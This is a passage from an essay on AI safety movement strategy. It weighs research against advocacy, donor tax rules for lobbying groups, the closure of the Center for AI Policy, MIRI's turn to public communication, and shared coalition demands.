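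Safety groups seem to have had little access to the White House's decisions. In August the White House gave a few technology companies an outline of its voluntary framework for reviewing new models. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right then had to ask for the details in an open letter. They may have had private contacts, but organisations with good contacts rarely need to write one.

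### After the midterms

Anthropic had a full draft ready when Congress began to look ahead to 2027. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require outside reviews and incident reports from the largest developers. The bill borrows language from California's recent laws, so the work on those laws is still having an effect. But it would override some state rules on the same subjects. The government could block a model only by persuading a judge that the model might soon cause a disaster, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Advocates who want a lower threshold need a competing bill and a member of Congress to introduce it.

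Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other proposals, from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. The election gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Cruz said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. The change of majority makes some existing relationships less valuable, since Cruz will no longer chair the committee that handles much of AI policy. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own powers.

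In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still predicted that supporters of regulation would struggle, partly because Trump resists anything that could slow the industry. Green-Lowe's optimistic timetable allowed 29 months from the introduction of a popular bill to a change in what companies do. On that timetable, a bill introduced in January 2027 would change what companies do in June 2029, almost three years after the attack on Hugging Face.

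## When is specialisation still worthwhile?

Even with an opponent, an AI safety organisation may do best by putting all its effort into one kind of work. The case for doing so is strong when:

- its people are exceptionally good at that work
- the work needs so much practice, or has such high fixed costs, that part-time effort achieves little
- allies do the other kinds of work and will keep doing them
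- an opponent can't block the results.

Individual researchers often meet these conditions. A whole field rarely does, because it has no outside ally to do the work it neglects.

### Exceptional ability

In his 2024 exchange with Dai, Ngo argued for specialising on the grounds that impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people achieve far more than everyone else. He thought that a community excels at something by finding people with a natural inclination to be among the best in the world at it. Skilled political fighters who turned to research, for example, would probably still produce little original thinking and would lose some of their power. He expected effective altruists who took up politics to have the same problem in reverse.

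If a few researchers produce most of the useful work, that is a good reason to keep them in research but a weak reason to keep everyone else there. Suppose ten researchers produce 50, 20, 10, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 units of useful work a year, or 100 in total. If the five least productive became advocates, the field would lose only 10% of its research.

It is hard to tell early on who will be best at research. If five of the ten left at random, research output would fall by half on average. So it makes sense to let people try research for a year or two before they decide, and to treat an average result as a reason to consider other work.

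Ngo's argument also assumes that the community is a fixed group of people with fixed talents. But his own method of finding people with a natural inclination for the work would find good lobbyists too. A community of researchers can recruit people who are already excellent at politics if it is willing to pay them and listen to them.

### Should researchers retrain?

A researcher thinking of becoming an advocate has to compare what she would achieve with what she would give up. Let *k* be how good she would be at advocacy, as a fraction of a specialist advocate. She should switch only if:

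*k* × (value of a specialist's advocacy) > value of her research

If she would be 0.3 as good as a specialist, specialist advocacy has to be worth more than 3.3 times her research.

| Her skill compared with a specialist's | How much more valuable specialist advocacy must be |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 1.25 times |

The other half of the comparison comes from the earlier model of a policy project, with 78 units of effort in research and 22 in advocacy, roughly the current US ratio. If opposition is 100, one more unit of specialist advocacy is worth 5.8 times as much as one more unit of research, so a researcher with a skill of 0.3 should switch to advocacy. If opposition is only 10, it is worth 2.2 times as much, and she should stay in research.

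As researchers switch to advocacy, research becomes scarcer and so more valuable. With opposition of 100, it is worth moving about 19 of the 78 researchers, which raises the value of the project by only 5%. Using those 19 salaries to hire specialist advocates instead would raise it by 40%, because the group can move money between tasks much more easily than it can move skill.

The field could change its mix of skills a good deal without anyone losing a job, by hiring different people from now on, because the largest funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Specialists from outside would have to learn about AI safety first, but this may not take long. According to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several participants in a discussion thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough in weeks for most generalist roles, such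 as running programmes or organisations. The judgement and outside contacts that senior roles need take years to build, sometimes decades.

One of Green-Lowe's readers argued that the difficulty of switching is instead a reason to pay for both AI research and AI policy promotion, because very few people can do both and their time is mostly not interchangeable. That is right about the people already in the field, but the donors who pay their salaries still have to choose between research and policy.

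A single value of *k* can also hide large differences between tasks. A researcher who is poor at persuading a hostile congressional office may be better than any lobbyist at explaining a test result to a committee. She can give evidence a few times a year without leaving research.

### Practice and fixed costs

People usually get better at a job by doing it full-time. Suppose a researcher who becomes an advocate is 30% as effective as a specialist advocate in her first year, 60% in her second and 90% after that. Over two years she averages 45%, so a specialist's advocacy would have to be worth about 2.2 times as much as her research for the switch to be worthwhile. Over five years she averages 72%, and it would have to be worth only about 1.4 times as much. Someone who expects the decisive period to end within two years therefore has more reason to stay with what she already does well.

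Specialising also saves time, because keeping up with a field takes as long for someone who works in it part-time as for someone who works in it full-time. Suppose it takes ten hours a week to keep up with the research literature, and another ten to keep up with legislators and their staff. In a 40-hour week, a person who does both jobs has 20 hours left, while a specialist has 30. Two specialists therefore have 60 hours between them, compared with 40 for two people who each do both jobs.

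That is a stronger reason for individuals to specialise than for organisations to. An organisation with 30 staff can employ both full-time researchers and full-time advocates. One professional moving into AI safety described how this could work. A researcher briefs the organisation's leaders on a result, a policy specialist works out what it means for regulation, a lawyer drafts text that a regulator could use, and a communications specialist prepares a version that officials can understand. The researcher still presents the work at a technical conference, and the professional thought that much of the field stopped there.

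A small organisation can't afford that team, so it has more reason to pick one job, but it may still be too small to do that job well. For example, a lobbying group needs legal advice and people who know several parts of Congress before it can accomplish much, so a group with half the budget may achieve much less than half as much.

### Can allies be relied on?

Military alliances also have to choose how to divide work against an opponent. *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1967) points out that when one ally weakens a common enemy, the others benefit too, and it treats this benefit as a kind of trade. In NATO, for example, the United States might provide the missiles, Britain the navy and Turkey the infantry, and each would benefit from the others' protection.

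They thought an alliance of independent countries would usually fall short of this. It would produce too little defence, because each member ignores the benefit to the others, and the members who could produce each kind of defence most cheaply wouldn't necessarily be the ones producing it.

AI safety groups can have the same difficulty. Suppose a lobbyist would cost $200,000 a year, and her work would be worth $100,000 a year to each of three research groups. Together they would gain more than she costs, but none of them will hire her alone. If the groups cared only about reducing the danger from AI, one of them would count the benefit to all three and hire her, but each has to show its own donors what it achieved. A donor who supports all three can solve the problem by paying for the lobbyist directly.

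Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, argued that larger members bear more than their proportional share of the burden, and supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. Later scholars disputed how well the theory fits. More than twenty years afterwards, *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* said it was still very much in doubt what the claim that America's allies were free riders meant, and presented evidence against it. Among AI safety donors, though, it can be sensible to leave a cost to the largest donor. If Coefficient Giving will pay for any good technical project, a smaller donor adds little by offering to fund the same one, and can look for work that Coefficient Giving won't fund.

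Two economists whose comments appear alongside the 1967 paper thought it overstated the case for specialisation. Richard Cooper agreed that allies share the benefit of deterring an attack, but argued that if deterrence fails, there may not be enough forces to defend everyone, and the allies' interests start to diverge. Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou gave the example of France, which doubted that the United States would run the same risks for Europe as for itself and had begun to build its own nuclear deterrent.

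Cooper and van Ypersele also noted that forces can have uses outside the alliance. An army can keep order at home, which a submarine's missiles can't do. A research group that keeps one or two policy staff benefits similarly, because they can tell its researchers which questions officials are asking.

Olson and Zeckhauser accepted that countries sometimes have good reason to prefer self-sufficiency. How much a safety group should keep for itself depends on how likely its ally is to stay. Suppose a group has ten staff, and its usefulness depends on somebody persuading governments to require its tests:

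| | Ally does the political work | Ally closes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten do research | 10 | 2 |
| Nine do research, one does policy work | 9 | 6 |

The group should put everyone into research only if it is more than 80% sure that its ally will still be there. That standard is hard to meet because many advocacy groups depend on one or two large donors.

Leaving part of the field undefended also shows an opponent where to attack. In the same volume, Paul Clark warned against giving up some possible battles to win others, since the enemy could then choose to fight the abandoned ones and make the rest of the effort worthless. He recommended keeping some forces mobile. He was more willing to give up a whole theatre of war, because a defeat there affects the other theatres less.

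The industry's campaign against state AI laws moved from Congress to the White House in 2025. If every safety group had specialised in Congress, they could have done little against the executive order that followed. Staff who can work on a state bill one month and a federal agency's consultation the next are the groups' closest equivalent to Clark's mobile forces, even if they know each venue less well than a specialist would.

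### When an opponent can't block the work

A research group needs its allies much less if companies will use its results voluntarily. Suppose the same ten-person group works on a technique that makes AI products more reliable. If nobody does political work, companies still use the technique enough for the group to achieve 8 instead of 2. Moving one person to policy raises this only to 8.1, so the group should put all ten into research unless it is more than about 90% sure that its ally will close.

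A slow safety test is at the other extreme. The same group may work on both, so it can reasonably specialise completely in one project and keep policy staff for another.

Opponents can block advocacy too. A campaign group that persuades people in every meeting but loses the vote may achieve nothing, while an unused research paper can still become useful later. Advocates therefore have more reason than researchers to pursue several routes to success, such as a state bill and a company's voluntary policy as well as a federal law.

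### Which donors should pay for lobbying?

Donors can also divide the work. Most private foundations won't support 501(c)(4) lobbying groups, and neither will many donor-advised funds (accounts from which people recommend grants to charities) and company matching schemes. Individuals can give to these groups, but their donations aren't tax-deductible.

A calculation from 2026 shows what this costs a rich American. Donors can no longer deduct the part of their giving that falls within the first 0.5% of their income, and the deduction saves top earners at most 35% of the rest. For somebody with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3):

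cost = $1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750

For the same personal cost, she could give about $659,000 to a 501(c)(4). The lobbying group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to make up the difference. State taxes can raise that multiple, and giving shares instead of cash also changes it.

The tax difference can disappear for smaller gifts. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction, whether or not the gift pays for lobbying. Such donors have a comparative advantage in funding lobbying because they lose no deduction by choosing it.

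Small donors are also badly placed to judge which group is effective, because lobbyists do much of their work in private and few small donors know enough about Congress to evaluate it. ControlAI, which publishes more about its work than most groups, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more when the calculation was published. Some donors could pool their money and pay somebody to choose, though that would create another grantmaker with its own preferences.

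One critic of the calculation argued that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than the one between tax categories. PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now spends much of its money on public communication, are both 501(c)(3)s. The calculation's author agreed, but defended the tax categories as a guide to which groups foundations won't support. The critic replied that most of the 501(c)(3) advocacy groups were short of money too, because few big donors like advocacy about catastrophic risk.

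The critic is probably right that a donor shouldn't choose by legal form alone. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports an assessment that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on a wide range of AI issues, was not very short of money because Open Philanthropy had given large grants to both its arms. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), also had plenty of money by mid-2026. An extra $50,000 would matter far more to a small lobbying group with three months of savings.

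### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's organisation, specialised in asking Congress for strong laws against catastrophic risk. Its staff had 406 meetings with congressional offices in two years and held eight briefings. They also drafted a licensing law for advanced AI, and offices accepted their proposed changes to other bills in three cases. None of this shows how much difference the Center made, and a former employee who defended its work said nobody really knew.

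In 2025, Green-Lowe announced that the Center for AI Policy's usual donors had declined to fund it and that it had money for only 30 more days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make things harder for later advocates. That June, the center stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It kept a small reserve for reviewing important federal bills in confidence, and said it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart. At that rate, Redwood's 2025 grant would have funded the center for about twenty years.

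The former employee thought both the Center and its donors were responsible. The Center had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. He blamed donors more when he began his account, but people who knew the funding world persuaded him that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more than he had thought.

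He still believed that donors set too high a standard for advocacy. They worry that a clumsy campaign could make AI partisan or lead to a bad law, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes money. He also counted about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts on the staff of major funders. He guessed that about 2.5% of the field's money went to direct lobbying, though he thought it could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

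Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, which suggests that it was willing to pay for lobbying, but not for the Center's. This fits the view that the Center's mistakes put donors off. But Americans for Responsible Innovation also works on present-day harms, so Open Philanthropy may equally have been reluctant to fund a group that talked bluntly about catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center more than once, so donors weren't unanimous.

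Whatever its cause, the Center's closure shows the risk of specialising because an ally is doing the political work. The former employee knew of no other advocacy organisation still developing laws as ambitious as the Center's. A researcher who had been counting on the Center to take licensing proposals to Congress had at most a month's public notice.

### MIRI's change of strategy

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build AI more intelligent than humans without a catastrophe. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. Many research groups are considering the same switch.

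MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time. As MIRI explained in its strategy update, they had also become somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop, partly because ChatGPT had made policymakers willing to discuss extinction. In terms of the switching rule, they had concluded that more of their own technical research was worth very little, so even mediocre advocacy would be an improvement. A research group that still believes in its work can't simply copy MIRI's move to advocacy.

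Readers of the update questioned whether the skills would transfer. One pointed out that MIRI had probably recruited people for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving the problem. Another predicted that MIRI would win little political influence but would discourage people from technical research.

The change took time, and MIRI was still setting up several new teams at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024). When Roko, a forum user, asked what the organisation was doing, a member of its communications team replied that the switch was much of the reason 2024 had looked quiet from outside, and that MIRI's 501(c)(3) status limited its work in Washington.

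In 2025, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Millions of people saw interviews with them. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, and that conversations with policymakers had become noticeably more productive than a year earlier. That November, MIRI's chief executive testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

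These are MIRI's own reports of its success, and MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, which would have made officials more attentive anyway. Still, the results go against the prediction that a research organisation would make no progress with the public. One reason may be that Yudkowsky had been writing for general readers for many years, so his skill at public communication was never as low as 0.3 of a specialist's.

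MIRI still does some research. Its projected 2026 budget put $3.2 million into outreach, $2.3 million into research (mostly on governance) and $2.6 million into running costs. The governance researchers drafted an international agreement to accompany the book's argument, so advocates had a concrete proposal to show people. In 2026, MIRI also started a news channel, AI StopWatch, and published a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI.

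Donors responded better to MIRI than they had to the Center for AI Policy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that a December appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. That was below the $6 million target but more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser had raised. About 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new. Then Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

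MIRI had several advantages over the Center, including a long-standing reputation and donors who could deduct their gifts. It also expected to have $10 million in reserve at the end of 2025 even if its appeal raised nothing. An organisation without savings would have found it much harder to get through a quiet year of retraining and recruitment.

### Why do training programmes mostly produce researchers?

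In 2026, about 20 fellowship programmes trained AI safety researchers and expected more than 2,000 fellows in total, while about seven trained people for other work and expected only about 300. In 2025, the Center's former employee found no programme that prepared people to go straight into AI safety advocacy.

Research is easier to teach and judge in a few months than building relationships with legislators. A fellow can finish a paper in that time and show it to an employer. People who run fellowship programmes say the programmes also attract people who are open to several careers and tend to steer them towards research.

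The same people reported that an organisation advertising a research job often gets dozens of qualified applicants. For other jobs, it may get hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people with the basic qualifications. They were launching a fellowship for non-researchers, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. They also thought that new researchers outside the top 10% were adding less than before, as one would expect if ability is heavy-tailed.

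Some accounts conflict with reports of a shortage of experienced people. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts wanted to move into AI safety, but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous six to twelve months. Someone who runs a career course for experienced professionals was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the course attracted many of them.

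Both accounts could be accurate. Employers count applicants as qualified only if they already know a good deal about AI safety and care strongly about it, and few professional lobbyists do. If lobbyists can learn enough in weeks, employers could find more good candidates by not requiring that knowledge up front and teaching people after hiring them. Strong commitment is harder to teach, and an advocate who doesn't share the organisation's aims may be too ready to trade them away. Advocacy groups may also mostly lack money for salaries, and training more people would not help a group that can't afford to employ them.

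### When does duplication help?

Safety organisations compete for a limited number of experienced people. If one group hires another's only lobbyist, the field gains nothing unless she does more good in the new job. A grant that lets a group outbid its allies can therefore achieve less than it appears to from that group's own accounts. Money spent on recruiting from outside the field avoids this problem.

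A second group working on the same task can be useful because the first might fail. If each has an independent 90% chance of success, adding the second group raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 90% to 99%. If each has only a 30% chance, it raises that chance from 30% to 51%. Duplication is therefore worth more on hard problems. It is worth much less if both groups use the same method and would fail for the same reason.

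Specialisation is still worthwhile for tasks that need doing only once. If two safety groups separately compile a list of every state AI bill, one of them has wasted its effort. But two groups that test the same AI model can catch each other's mistakes. Several advocates can also make a case more believable if officials see them as independent, though five letters with nearly identical wording are unlikely to have that effect.

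Advocates can also compete for officials' time. Some donors have worried that if one group gets a meeting with an official, a better group won't. The Center's former employee replied that an official's interest can grow with attention. Representative Bill Foster spoke at a Center event that demonstrated AI risks, and later attended other groups' events on AI safety. One politician's example is weak evidence, and he may already have been interested. The donors' worry seems more reasonable for a busy staffer who has half an hour a year for a proposal.

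Specialising by style can also help, even when groups want the same thing. *Corporate campaigns work*, a post about what AI safety can learn from animal welfare, describes how groups such as Compassion in World Farming work closely with companies while The Humane League pressures them. A company that wants to avoid a public campaign has a reason to talk to the friendlier group, and one organisation would find it hard to do both.

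Green-Lowe tried to coordinate American AI safety advocates and found it only somewhat helpful. The groups had different funders, principles and interests, and sharing their plans didn't make them settle on one task. A large donor could do more by offering to pay for work nobody has taken on. But a donor who also discourages every overlap may leave only one group in contact with an important institution.

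### Shared demands

Groups can coordinate on what they ask for even if they can't agree on who does what. The best-known example is the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), an alliance of organisations in many countries that asked governments for a treaty banning the weapons. *Towards a Global Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Miller, 2024) credits ICAN with a crucial part in the treaty that resulted in 2017, the year ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. Miller attributes the campaign's success to its structure, message and model of campaigning.

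A shared demand for a treaty makes specialisation safer, because a national group can work on its own government while its partners work on others, and all of their results count towards the same treaty. But ICAN's success was limited, because no country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty it campaigned for. An AI treaty without the United States or China would have a similar weakness, however many other governments signed it.

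AI safety groups disagree about how specific a shared demand should be. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for international limits but doesn't endorse any particular one, leaving the definitions to later talks among scientists and diplomats. This made it easier for more than 200 prominent people to sign, but it also postponed the hardest disagreements. Two governments could both support the call while planning to prohibit different things. Segerie, whose organisation works on defining the limits, has said that far more people agree about the risks than about the solutions.

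PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argues that a movement needs one clear, defensible demand. It says the people it organises around a pause will also support other serious safety policies. If so, more moderate groups can benefit from its members' support without adopting its demand.

MIRI also favours a narrow demand, but wants a wide range of people to support it. *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, advises against taking a position on AI art or military robots, since people who disagree about those could still support a ban on superintelligence. Anton Leicht doubts that a broad coalition would stay focused on one demand. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he predicts that simplistic ideas would probably come to dominate an AI safety movement, and that it would confuse the policy debate with unworkable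 proposals.

His worry applies more to a permanent movement than to an alliance on a single bill. For instance, writers who want payment for training data and researchers who fear an AI takeover could both support compulsory incident reporting without agreeing on anything else. They would need to settle the bill's text in advance and accept that some of them may oppose one another on the next bill.
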